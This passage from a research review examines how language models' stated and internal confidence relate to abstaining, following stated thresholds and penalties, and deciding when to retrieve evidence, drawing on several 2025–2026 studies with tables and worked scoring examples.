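In phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues altered Gemma's activations to test whether its confidence affects how often it abstains. They averaged its activations over 25 questions on which it was confident and subtracted the average over 25 on which it was less confident. They then added this difference to Gemma's activations, or subtracted it from them, on 500 new questions. Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions when they changed nothing, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

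They estimate that about two thirds of this effect came from probability moving between the abstention option and the real answers. Another quarter came from a change in how much confidence the model needed before answering.

The result depends on how the paper defined confidence. It sorted the questions by the gap between the probability of Gemma's best answer and the probability that Gemma would abstain, so the pattern it added included some of the tendency to abstain. Adding that pattern could have changed abstention even if confidence in the answer mattered less than the paper suggests. The result is good evidence that an internal signal related to confidence controls the decision to abstain, but weaker evidence that the signal is the model's estimate of being right.

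### What the stated number measures

Kumaran and colleagues also found that stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even after controlling for token confidence. This is a little surprising, because stated confidence was worse than token confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two measures were only moderately correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4, so stated confidence seems to reflect something that affects the decision to abstain and that token confidence doesn't capture.

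In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (June 2026), Kumaran had eight models answer questions and state their confidence, without mentioning that a decision would follow. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to send it to a user or reply "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and confidence format. The difference was about as large for the four reasoning models as for the other four. For token confidence, the average difference was close to zero.

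This difference alone doesn't show that stated confidence measures something other than correctness. The exact model from the hundred-question example states its true chances of being correct, which are 90%, 50% and 20%. If it abstains below 75%, its stated confidence predicts its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but predicts correctness with an AUROC of 0.82, a difference of 0.18.

To address this problem, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token confidence could predict. In the four models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but not correctness (0.49). In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer, before any mention of abstaining, predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with only 0.66. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence largely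 measures the model's readiness to commit to its answer.

These results also fit a less striking explanation: stated confidence may be the model's estimate of being right, with large errors that carry over into its behaviour. For example, a model might wrongly judge an answer to be 90% likely to be right, state 90%, and send the answer. The misjudgement affects both the stated number and the decision to send, but not whether the answer is right. On either explanation, asking a model whether it stands by an answer gives little independent check on its stated confidence.

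The models' decisions to answer or abstain did carry some information about correctness. With the main prompt, the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after right ones in every combination, by 3 to 26 percentage points.

### Instructed thresholds

In phase 4 of the earlier study, Kumaran and colleagues gave the models a confidence threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The prompt told the model to privately estimate its chance of being right, answer if the estimate was above the threshold, and otherwise choose option 5 to ask a better-informed model. Abstention rose with the threshold in all four models. Confidence from phase 1 still predicted which questions they declined, so both the model's confidence and the instruction affected the decision.

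But the models did not apply the threshold accurately. The table applies the researchers' fitted curves for three of the models to a question on which the model has 80% confidence. A model that followed the rule would switch from answering to abstaining when the threshold passed 80%.

| Model | Threshold at which it abstains half the time | Chance of abstaining when the threshold is 20 points higher |
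|---|---|---|
| Perfect rule-follower | 80% | 100% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 76% | 62% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54% | 77% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 66% |

DeepSeek switches between answering and abstaining at nearly the right point on average, but its individual decisions depend only weakly on the threshold. GPT-4o is too cautious. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was 10%. With four options, even a random guess has a 25% chance of being right, so GPT-4o should have answered all of them.

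Gemma's result also depended on the wording. With the prompt used for the other models, it abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, which would have suggested that it ignored the rule. The researchers generated 20 rewordings and chose the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. The effect wasn't limited to that prompt, since 13 of the 20 produced more than 80% abstention at the same threshold.

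### Penalties for wrong answers

Giving a penalty instead of a threshold makes the task harder, because the model has to work out the threshold itself. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models this way, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. Its test, RiskEval, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducts up to 100 points for a wrong answer. A penalty of 10 implies a threshold of 91%, and 100 implies 99%.

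The models answered almost every question at every penalty, and their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty. The clearest case is GPT-5-nano, which stated 51% confidence on average on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. Based on these confidence levels, it should have declined most questions at penalties of 10 or more, but its decisions matched its stated confidence only 19% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference to any of them.

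Wang and colleagues then applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence themselves. At penalties of 10 or more, this improved all ten models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam. Divided by one plus the penalty, the scores rose from between −0.86 and −0.52 to between −0.46 and just below zero. All ten models still did worse than a program that always abstained, which would have scored zero. Wang and colleagues argue that models often know they may be wrong but don't act on it. The models indeed didn't act on their stated confidence on these questions, but that confidence was also much too high to be a safe basis for decisions.

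The prompt may have encouraged answering, because the instruction to provide a "best answer" and state confidence came just after the points for abstaining. The results therefore show that announcing a penalty isn't enough to make a model cautious, but these models might still follow an explicit threshold.

### Announced payoffs and principles

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a prompt designed to encourage well-chosen abstentions. The prompt asks the model to state its confidence, gives the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know", and lists five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, the researchers made the model guess anyway to see whether the withheld answer would have been right.

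Without these instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 97% of PopQA questions, and 53% of its answers were wrong. With the full prompt, it answered 56%, and 36% of those answers were wrong. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right, so it did much better than abstaining at random.

Each part of the prompt affected the decision. GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions when the prompt left out the announced points, 68% when it left out the principles, and only 25% when it left out the request for confidence. In the last case, its abstentions were also less well targeted. Stating a number therefore seems to change what the model does, here by stopping it from withholding too many right answers. Just telling models to say "I don't know" when uncertain was less reliable. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions and Llama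 3 8B only 0.2%.

The researchers also gave GPT-5 mini some extreme payoffs and left out the five principles. The threshold column below shows the probability of being correct above which answering earns more than abstaining.

| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Threshold | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 48% | 90% |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 40% | 94% |
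| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 47% | 91% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never answer | 78% | 68% |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 should have made GPT-5 mini decline nearly everything, but it had almost no effect. This agrees with RiskEval. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 made the model much more cautious, but it still gave 68% of its right answers, even though "I don't know" then earned far more than any answer could. The model doesn't seem to work out what the payoffs imply.

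### One formatting line against the threshold

Moon compared the effect of a threshold directly with the effect of wording. The main tests used 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, from three stages of training of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They answered trivia questions under Kalai and colleagues' rule, with the threshold stated in the prompt. Half of the prompts also contained one extra line: 'Reply with only your answer, or with "I abstain".'

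At a threshold of 75%, that line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. The table shows the share of questions declined and includes some of the other open models tested.

| Model | No extra line, 50% threshold | No extra line, 90% threshold | Extra line, 50% threshold | Extra line, 90% threshold |
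|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 checkpoints | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 59% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 66% | 66% | 79% | 80% |

A model that already declines 93% of questions has little room to decline more, but that can't be the whole explanation. Abstention fell slightly when the prompts left the line out, and it rose by at most 3.4 points in four other models that were declining between 38% and 66% of questions.

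The extra line raised abstention from 4% to 54% even when the prompt contained no scoring rule. Other wording changes also affected abstention. At a threshold of 75%, the abstention rate was 35% with one paraphrase of the rule and 10% with another. The rate was 9% with a request to keep the reply short, and 55% with permission to say "I don't know" and no threshold.

Stated confidence had little effect on these decisions. Without the extra line, the checkpoints answered only about 6 percentage points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. Most checkpoints stated at least 90% confidence nearly every time, which left few low-confidence answers to compare. The difference also disappeared under a simpler grading method, so it is weak evidence either way.

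### Why a high abstention rate is not enough

With the extra line, the average checkpoint abstained on 91% of questions at a threshold of 75% and on about as many at 50%, so the threshold can't explain its high abstention rate.

The abstention rate alone doesn't show whether a model declines the right questions or adjusts its decisions when the threshold changes. In the hundred-question example, the exact model declines 50 questions at a threshold of 75% and scores 30 points. A model with the same knowledge that declines 50 at random has the same abstention rate, but its expected score is −22. A third model might decline the right 50 questions at 75% and the same 50 at a threshold of 10%. At 10%, it should answer everything and score 60 points, but it scores only about 44.

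Moon therefore also checked individual questions for consistency. If a model declines a question at a threshold of 50%, its chance of being right should be below 50%, so it should not answer it at 90%. Without the extra line, the checkpoints broke this rule on an average of 13.5% of questions across five thresholds, and one version of OLMo 3 broke it on 40%. The stated threshold might have changed the model's belief about its answer, so a reversal is not necessarily a failure to apply the threshold.

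Even the abstention rate depends on how a researcher counts abstentions. For one reasoning model, a language model that graded the replies counted 20% as abstentions, while a rule that looked for a phrase such as "I don't know" in the first sentence counted 1%.

### Telling the model its chance of being right

A model might fail to follow a threshold because it lacks an accurate estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Moon tested this with a prompt that gave the checkpoint its own earlier answer, the probability that the answer was correct, and the threshold. The checkpoint then only had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining. If the answer has an 80% chance of being correct, for example, the checkpoint should give it at a threshold of 50% or 75% and abstain at 90%.

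The 12 checkpoints averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means switching exactly when the rule requires. They scored 0.182 when the prompt left out the actual question and asked about an unspecified quiz answer. Not knowing their own accuracy therefore can't fully explain why these models ignored the threshold. The test is less clear for two of the four model families, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, because they gave their own judgement of the answer about as much weight as the supplied probability.

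Two larger models did better, with Qwen3-14B scoring 0.46 and Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) scoring 0.31, though on only 20 questions each. But when they had to judge their own answers in the format with the extra line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention by only 3.4 percentage points for Qwen3-14B and 2.6 for Phi-4. Their ability to compare two given numbers did not lead them to apply a threshold to their own knowledge.

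### Why the studies disagree

These studies mostly agree that confidence has some influence on abstention, but they disagree about whether models respond to a stated threshold or penalty. Model size probably explains part of the disagreement. The models that responded to thresholds in Kumaran and colleagues' study had 27 to 671 billion parameters, while Moon's main checkpoints had at most 8 billion. The frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested also abstained more as the threshold rose. But size can't be the only reason, since two OLMo models with 32 billion parameters in Moon's tests and the large models in RiskEval hardly responded.

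The format of the question probably also matters. In the multiple-choice test, abstaining was one of five numbered options, and the prompt instructed the model to estimate its chance first and then compare it with the threshold. In RiskEval, the model was asked for a best answer and had to convert a penalty into a threshold itself. The better results with explicit steps fit work by Wu and colleagues (2025), cited by Moon, in which models made better decisions when researchers separated answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

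The strongest evidence about the effect of wording comes from Gemma 3 27B, which barely responded to the threshold with one prompt but responded strongly with another on the same questions. A model's failure to respond to a threshold under a single prompt is therefore weak evidence that it can't follow one.

Rewarding abstention had an effect in Zong and colleagues' study, which seems to conflict with Moon's results. The threshold in Moon's prompts is also the reward for abstaining, yet raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 did little. Moon suggests that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns, which would explain the small effect. None of these studies varied model size, question format and wording together, so they can't show how much each contributes.

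### Training a model to follow the threshold

Moon also fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 2,300 trivia questions with thresholds in the prompt. The training examples gave an answer when recalibrated P(True) was above the threshold and "I don't know" when it wasn't. The first version, trained at thresholds of 50% and 90%, answered 31% of test questions when the threshold was 50% but only 17% when it was 30%, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers. At a threshold of 75%, it scored no better than a program that always abstains.

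A second version, trained at four thresholds, behaved more sensibly. It answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, from 64% at a threshold of 30% to 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. It made inconsistent decisions on 0.1% of questions, compared with 14.6% for the first version. It also scored above zero at thresholds of 40% and 60%, which were not used in training.

At 75%, however, the second version still did no better than always abstaining. It also failed a test Moon had set in advance, which checked whether its decisions at a new threshold matched the training rule for that threshold better than the rule for a neighbouring one. Like the first version, it lost its caution when prompted for a short reply. The second version had more thresholds and 50% more training examples, and Moon trained it only once, so it isn't clear which change helped.

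### Applying the threshold outside the model

Alternatively, the model can always answer, and a program can decide whether to show the answer. Moon's program compared recalibrated P(True) with the threshold, so raising the threshold can never increase the number of answers shown. The table compares this method with letting the 12 checkpoints choose whether to answer, in the format with the extra line. Points are per hundred questions, on the scale where abstaining scores 0.

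| Threshold | Answered, model decides | Right among those | Points | Answered, program decides | Right among those | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 82% | 5 | 46% | 71% | 18 |
| 75% | 9% | 84% | 3 | 17% | 82% | 5 |
| 90% | 8% | 81% | −5 | 4% | 89% | 1 |

The program clearly did better at 50%, mainly because it answered many more questions. When Moon compared equal numbers of answers, P(True) was not clearly better than the models at choosing which questions to answer. At 75%, the difference in points is small enough that it could be due to chance. At 90%, the program did slightly better, but changing the grades of about three replies per checkpoint would remove that advantage.

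These results also depend on recalibration with labelled answers from the same set of questions. Without it, answering only when P(True) passed a 75% threshold scored about −40 points per hundred questions. In a separate test on OLMo 3 7B, recalibrating with 200 labels from other trivia questions was enough to beat always abstaining at the 75% threshold, but 100 labels were too few.

The program failed when Moon recalibrated it on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA's more obscure questions. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 29% of the questions and scored below zero, about 28 points per hundred questions worse than the models' own decisions with the extra line. When Moon recalibrated it on PopQA and used it on TriviaQA, it was too cautious. It still scored about 21 points per hundred questions better than the models' own decisions at a threshold of 50%, but there was no clear difference at 75%.

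## Stating, abstaining and searching compared on the same questions

A fair comparison of stating, abstaining and searching must use the same questions and the same penalty for a wrong answer for all three. The hundred-question example can provide both. The exact model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 50 questions, a 50% chance on each of 30 and a 20% chance on each of 20, and its stated confidence matches these chances.

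### The hundred questions under one set of costs

At a penalty of 3, where the threshold is 75%, a reader who uses only the answers stated with at least 75% confidence scores 30 points, the same as with a model that abstains below 75%. Whether the model states its confidence or abstains matters only to a reader who ignores the stated confidence. That reader scores −44 if the model answers every question.

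With a penalty of 0.5, the threshold drops to one third. A reader who follows the stated confidence uses 80 answers, of which 60 are right, and scores 50. The same reader scores only 42.5 with a model that still abstains below 75%. Even a reader who ignores the stated confidence scores 46 with the model that answers everything.

Suppose the model searches on the 50 questions where its confidence is below 75%, and 80% of its answers to them are then right. At a penalty of 3, those answers add 40 − 3 × 10 = 10 points, or 0.2 points per search, so searching beats abstaining only if each search deducts less than 0.2 points. At a penalty of 0.5, the same searches add 27.5 points to the careful reader's score, so searching improves that score only if each search deducts less than 0.55 points.

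Searching is worth much more if the model can detect when a search has failed. Suppose 40 of the 50 searches find a good page and lead to 38 right answers, while the other 10 find nothing useful and lead to 2. The total is still 40 right out of 50, but if the model abstains after the 10 failed searches, searching adds 38 − 3 × 2 = 32 points at a penalty of 3 per wrong answer, or 0.64 per search. The table leaves out the cost of searching.

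| What happens | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers everything, reader ignores confidence | 46 | −44 | −260 |
| Model answers everything, reader follows confidence | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Model abstains below 75% | 42.5 | 30 | 0 |
| Model searches below 75%, then always answers | 77.5 | 40 | −50 |
| Model searches below 75%, abstains if the search fails | 79.5 | 62 | 20 |

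At a penalty of 9, searching and then always answering does worse than never answering, because an 80% chance of being right is too low to offset the penalty.

### What miscalibration does to each option

At a penalty of 3, the overconfident model's stated figures of 95%, 80% and 60% bring the score down to 0, whether the reader or the model applies the threshold. But a reader who has learned that this model's 80% answers are right only 50% of the time can ignore them and bring the score back up to 30. If the model doesn't state its confidence, the reader sees 80 answers without figures and can't tell which ones to ignore.

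Overconfidence also stops the model from searching where it should. The overconfident model searches only on the 20 questions where it states 60%, and it answers from memory the 30 questions where its true chance of being right is 50%. The flat model, which states 64% every time, searches on all 100 questions. The table assumes a penalty of 3, a deduction of 0.1 points per search, no abstaining after a search, and no change in accuracy from searching on the 50 easy questions.

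| Model | Reader follows confidence, or model abstains | Model searches below 75% | Number of searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 30 | 35 | 50 |
| Overconfident | 0 | 2 | 20 |
| Flat | 0 | 30 | 100 |

With searching, the flat model loses points only through 50 unnecessary searches. With a penalty of 0.5 and no searching, miscalibration matters little. The reader then uses every answer from either miscalibrated model and scores 46 points instead of 50.

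### Training a model to abstain or selecting its answers

Terven and colleagues compared several ways of abstaining on the same questions, using Qwen3-14B without search. One method trained the model with reinforcement learning to answer or write "IDK", with a confidence threshold stated in the prompt. The others did not train the model, but used a program to withhold any answer whose estimated chance of being right was at or below the threshold.

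The program used one of two estimates. The first, which took less compute, was the model's own P(True), recalibrated with 500 TriviaQA questions. The second came from a learned selector, a copy of the same model fine-tuned to estimate whether a proposed answer to a question is right. It was trained on 8,000 of the original model's answers, marked right or wrong, and the researchers recalibrated its estimates in the same way.

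The tests used thresholds of 65% and 85%, neither of which appeared in the reinforcement learning. At a threshold of t, a right answer earns 1 − t points, a wrong answer loses t and an abstention scores 0. The results below are in points per hundred questions, averaged over both thresholds.

| Method | TriviaQA answered | Wrong among answers | Points | NQ-Open answered | Wrong among answers | Points |
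|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold in the prompt only | 79.4% | 42.9% | −14.1 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −27.9 |
| Best of four trained versions | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.9 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −2.3 |
| P(True), not recalibrated | 71.0% | 35.7% | −7.5 | 50.7% | 70.4% | −22.9 |
| P(True), recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 2.4 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −3.1 |
| Learned selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 4.2 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −1.2 |

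On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions than recalibrated P(True) and got a smaller share of them wrong. Nearly all the extra answers came at the 85% threshold, where recalibrated P(True) let through only 2 of 2,000 answers and the selector let through 21%, of which 11% were wrong. At the 65% threshold, both answered about 40% of the questions, but the selector's error rate was 16% and recalibrated P(True)'s was 23%.

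The selector did better because it was better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.85 compared with 0.78 for P(True). More labelled data alone didn't produce this advantage, because the results barely changed when the researchers used the selector's 8,000 labelled answers to adjust the original P(True) score.

Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious than the prompt alone did. But the changes tested, such as comparing more replies at a time or varying the threshold for each question, helped in some training runs and hurt in others. Only one of the four versions scored above zero on TriviaQA.

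On NQ-Open, every method did worse than a program that always abstains. The recalibration from TriviaQA didn't carry over. At the 85% threshold, the selector answered few questions, and a third of its answers were wrong, more than twice the 15% error rate that the threshold allows.

Strict grading accounts for some of these losses. In a partial human review of 150 replies, 40 that exact matching had marked wrong were right. Correcting the reviewed replies raised the selector's NQ-Open score to −0.4, close enough to zero that the difference could be chance. The selector's lead over P(True) on TriviaQA barely changed.

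### Why the threshold can cancel out in training

The training compared each reply with others to the same question. A reply became more likely if its reward was above the others' average, and less likely if it was below. This comparison can remove the threshold from the calculation.

Suppose the model gives eight answers to a question, six right and two wrong. A right answer earns 1 − t, and the other seven replies earn 5/7 − t on average. The difference is

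(1 − t) − (5/7 − t) = 2/7

For a wrong answer, the difference is −t − (6/7 − t) = −6/7. The threshold t cancels for both right and wrong answers, so the training signal is the same at 60% as at 90%. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones lose t/(1 − t), the threshold changes the size of these differences but not their sign, so training still gives the model no incentive to abstain.

Suppose one of the two wrong answers is an abstention instead. Its reward is 0, and the other seven replies earn 6/7 − t on average, so the difference is t − 6/7. At a threshold of 90%, the difference is 0.04 and abstaining becomes more likely. At 60%, it is −0.26 and abstaining becomes less likely. The threshold affects the choice between answering and abstaining only when the sampled replies include both.

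One of Terven and colleagues' controls suggests that the reward taught the model little about the threshold, though they don't claim that this explains their uneven results. They trained one version with varying thresholds in the prompt but a fixed 75% threshold in the reward. Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% lowered this version's coverage by 2.2 percentage points, compared with 2.0 points for the version whose reward used the threshold in the prompt.

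### Replaying the same answers with different confidence

Recalibration can also determine when a system searches. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (Chhikara, 2026) isolated this effect by storing each model's answers in advance. Three models answered questions from HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require combining several facts. Each model gave an answer and a stated confidence before seeing any evidence, and again after each of three batches of passages.

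A program then went through the stored answers twice, once with raw confidence and once with recalibrated confidence. It gave the current answer if confidence was at least 70%, and otherwise moved on to the next batch. If confidence was still too low after the third batch, it gave no answer. Both runs used the same answers and passages, so only the confidence figures could change the result.

The table shows the percentages of questions answered correctly and incorrectly, including for a system that always retrieves three times before answering. The scores, given per hundred questions, apply a penalty of 3 to the published results and subtract nothing for retrieval.

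| Questions and model | Raw: right / wrong | Recalibrated: right / wrong | Three retrievals: right / wrong | Score, raw | Score, recalibrated | Score, three retrievals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Mistral Small 4 | 42.1 / 57.9 | 46.3 / 9.4 | 83.0 / 17.0 | −132 | 18 | 32 |
| HotpotQA, gpt-oss-120b | 70.7 / 28.9 | 78.7 / 9.8 | 89.3 / 10.7 | −16 | 49 | 57 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen3-235B | 60.9 / 39.0 | 75.9 / 19.1 | 87.5 / 12.5 | −56 | 19 | 50 |
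| MuSiQue, Mistral Small 4 | 15.9 / 83.8 | 3.3 / 4.0 | 54.9 / 45.1 | −236 | −9 | −80 |
| MuSiQue, gpt-oss-120b | 45.6 / 45.8 | 28.9 / 7.1 | 61.7 / 38.3 | −92 | 8 | −53 |
| MuSiQue, Qwen3-235B | 41.7 / 53.7 | 38.8 / 26.5 | 60.3 / 39.7 | −119 | −41 | −59 |

With raw confidence, the system usually answered before it had used all the evidence. It could retrieve up to three times per question, but it averaged less than 0.5 retrievals on HotpotQA and between 0.26 and 1.16 on MuSiQue, depending on the model. On HotpotQA, Mistral averaged 0.07 retrievals per question and got most answers wrong. Recalibration raised that average to 2.44 and removed most of the errors, but left 44% of the questions unanswered. On MuSiQue, recalibration lowered the share of questions answered correctly for all three models, but it still improved every score at a penalty of 3 because it removed so many wrong answers.

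Always retrieving did best on HotpotQA before any penalty for retrieval. But with gpt-oss-120b, this strategy loses its lead over the recalibrated system if each retrieval deducts more than about 0.05 points, because the recalibrated system retrieved only 1.43 times per question. On the harder MuSiQue questions, being able to abstain mattered more than the extra evidence. Even so, only gpt-oss-120b beat always abstaining there, and a penalty of 0.03 points per retrieval would eliminate its advantage.

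Recalibration also stopped helping as evidence came in. Chhikara fitted it to answers given without evidence, where it cut Mistral's ECE from 0.442 to 0.025. After three batches of evidence, Mistral's ECE was 0.230 with recalibration and 0.154 without, and the other two models also did slightly worse with it. The adjustment was fitted to lower high confidence in answers from memory, and it seems to have kept lowering confidence in answers that now had good support.

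The 70% threshold also corresponded to different levels of accuracy on the two datasets, because the recalibration pooled them. On HotpotQA, between 80% and 89% of the answers that passed it were right. On MuSiQue, the figure was 80% for gpt-oss-120b but only 46% for Mistral. The passages always included text labeled in the datasets as containing the evidence, mixed with distractors, so real searches would probably help less.

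### Sending low-confidence questions to retrieval

Sah and colleagues tested a simpler rule, BeyondUncertainty, with live calls to the models in July 2026. A model gives a provisional answer and a confidence. If the confidence is below a threshold, the system retrieves up to five passages and asks the model again. The thresholds that worked best on separate questions were 90% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 100% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the system searched for the latter two unless they stated 100% confidence.

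The test used 500 questions from each of six datasets. The score is F1, which gives partial credit for words shared with the listed answer. The random system retrieved for the same number of questions as BeyondUncertainty but chose them without using confidence.

| System | F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always retrieve | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
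| Retrieve at random | 0.459 | 3.93 | 1,037 |
| BeyondUncertainty | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |
| Best of never and always, chosen afterwards | 0.523 | 3.97 | 1,055 |

BeyondUncertainty retrieved 20% fewer passages than always retrieving but used 28% more tokens, because asking for a provisional answer added more tokens than retrieving fewer passages saved. The method therefore makes sense only where searches are expensive compared with running the model.

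BeyondUncertainty's higher F1 may have little to do with stated confidence. GPT-5.5 stated less than 100% confidence so often that it retrieved on 98.5% of questions, yet its average F1 gain over always retrieving was 0.016, the same as the average for all three models. On one dataset, it retrieved for every question and still gained 0.015. Differences in the prompts or random variation must account for that gain, and they could also have inflated the lead over random retrieval. After correction for multiple tests, only 3 of the 18 comparisons with always retrieving showed a clear difference, two in favour of BeyondUncertainty and one against.

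### Whether confidence shows where help is worth its cost

In practice, some searches on doubtful questions help a great deal and others do nothing, although all were equally useful in the hundred-question calculation. Ning, Li and Kong (2026) measured this in *SearchHorizonBench* by running a DeepSeek model several times from the same starting point, with and without further search.

On 1,632 questions, search raised the chance of a right answer by 5.7 percentage points on average, but the gain varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21.4 points. The researchers also had a model forecast its chance of success with and without search. After recalibration, these forecasts identified the hard questions well. But none of the methods tested explained as much as 2% of the variation in how much search helped, and training on up to 1,100 questions barely improved this.

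On a smaller set of 400 questions, search raised accuracy from 69.4% to 73.6% and used about 5,800 more tokens per question. If the scoring deducts 0.005 points per thousand tokens, the penalty is 2.9 points per hundred questions, for 4.2 more right answers. Searching on every question is then barely worthwhile, so it matters a lot which questions the model searches on.

Recalibration can't fix this, because it changes the numbers without changing how they rank the cases. In *Calibration Is Not Control* (2026), recalibration cut the calibration error of a confidence score for agents doing simulated household tasks from 0.463 to 0.006, but didn't improve decisions based on the score. Among the cases that a related score marked as likely to fail, the best choice was to step in for 46% and to give up for 48%.

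Models are also poor at deciding when to seek help. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models that could either answer multiple-choice questions themselves or lose points to consult an expert. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0. At the largest deduction, even a right answer from the expert scored at most −0.5, so consulting always scored worse than answering alone. The models still consulted the expert on 21% to 94% of questions.

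In a second test, eight models could answer TriviaQA questions themselves or give up points for an answer from Qwen3-32B. The researchers kept both answers to each question fixed and let a program choose the one with the higher expected score. The program's choices scored 0.18 to 0.27 points more per question than the models' own, which fits Moon's finding that a threshold often works better when it is applied outside the model. But the program did just as well with each model's average accuracy as with its recalibrated stated confidence on each question, so all the benefit in this test came from doing the arithmetic correctly.

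### The nearest studies to a three-way test

No published study seems to compare hedged answers, abstention and search on the same questions under one set of penalties. *BalanceRAG* (Jia, Ye and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. Its system answers from memory when its uncertainty is low enough, and otherwise retrieves, then abstains if it is still too uncertain. It measures uncertainty by semantic entropy, not stated confidence, and never hedges.

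The system needs two thresholds, one for each stage. Lin and colleagues say these should be set together because the questions that reach retrieval are the ones hardest for the model, so testing the retrieval threshold on ordinary questions would be misleading. BalanceRAG tests pairs of thresholds on labelled questions and picks the pair that lets the system answer the most questions while keeping the error rate among its answers below a chosen limit.

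With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA and an 11% limit, abstaining without retrieval gave 1,780 right answers out of about 3,180 questions. Always retrieving and then abstaining on uncertain answers gave 2,036, and BalanceRAG gave 2,288. On SQuAD and Natural Questions, where the model was less accurate without retrieval, always retrieving usually gave slightly more right answers than BalanceRAG.

Using retrieval on a small share of the questions gave most of the gain. With a 15% limit on errors, the same Llama model answered 2,218 TriviaQA questions correctly without retrieval. Using retrieved answers for 17% of the questions raised this to 2,599, and using them for 40% raised it only to 2,727. These figures leave out the computation needed to measure semantic entropy.

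Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025) combine searching and abstaining in *MASH*. They penalize a model for each search during training, so that it learns to search only when it doesn't know the answer. A request to search can then count as "I don't know". Training a model to search can also make it less likely to abstain when it should. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that when a search agent was rewarded only for exactly matching the listed answer, its abstention rate on questions whose evidence the researchers had deleted fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 training steps.

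Hedged answers are harder to include because their value depends on what readers do with them, and experiments with people give mixed results. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting hedges as abstentions. Xie and colleagues, for example, told their grader to count "I am not sure" as abstaining.

*MARO* (2026) shows how much a system's results can depend on what counts as an abstention. It tested several retrieval systems on 100 questions about Korean policy reports, ten of which had no answer in the reports. One system refused all ten, but it also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 questions it could have answered. Another never plainly refused. On the ten unanswerable questions, it mostly replied that the information was missing and then offered something related. The second system handled these questions well if such replies count as abstentions, but failed on nearly all of them if they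 count as answers.
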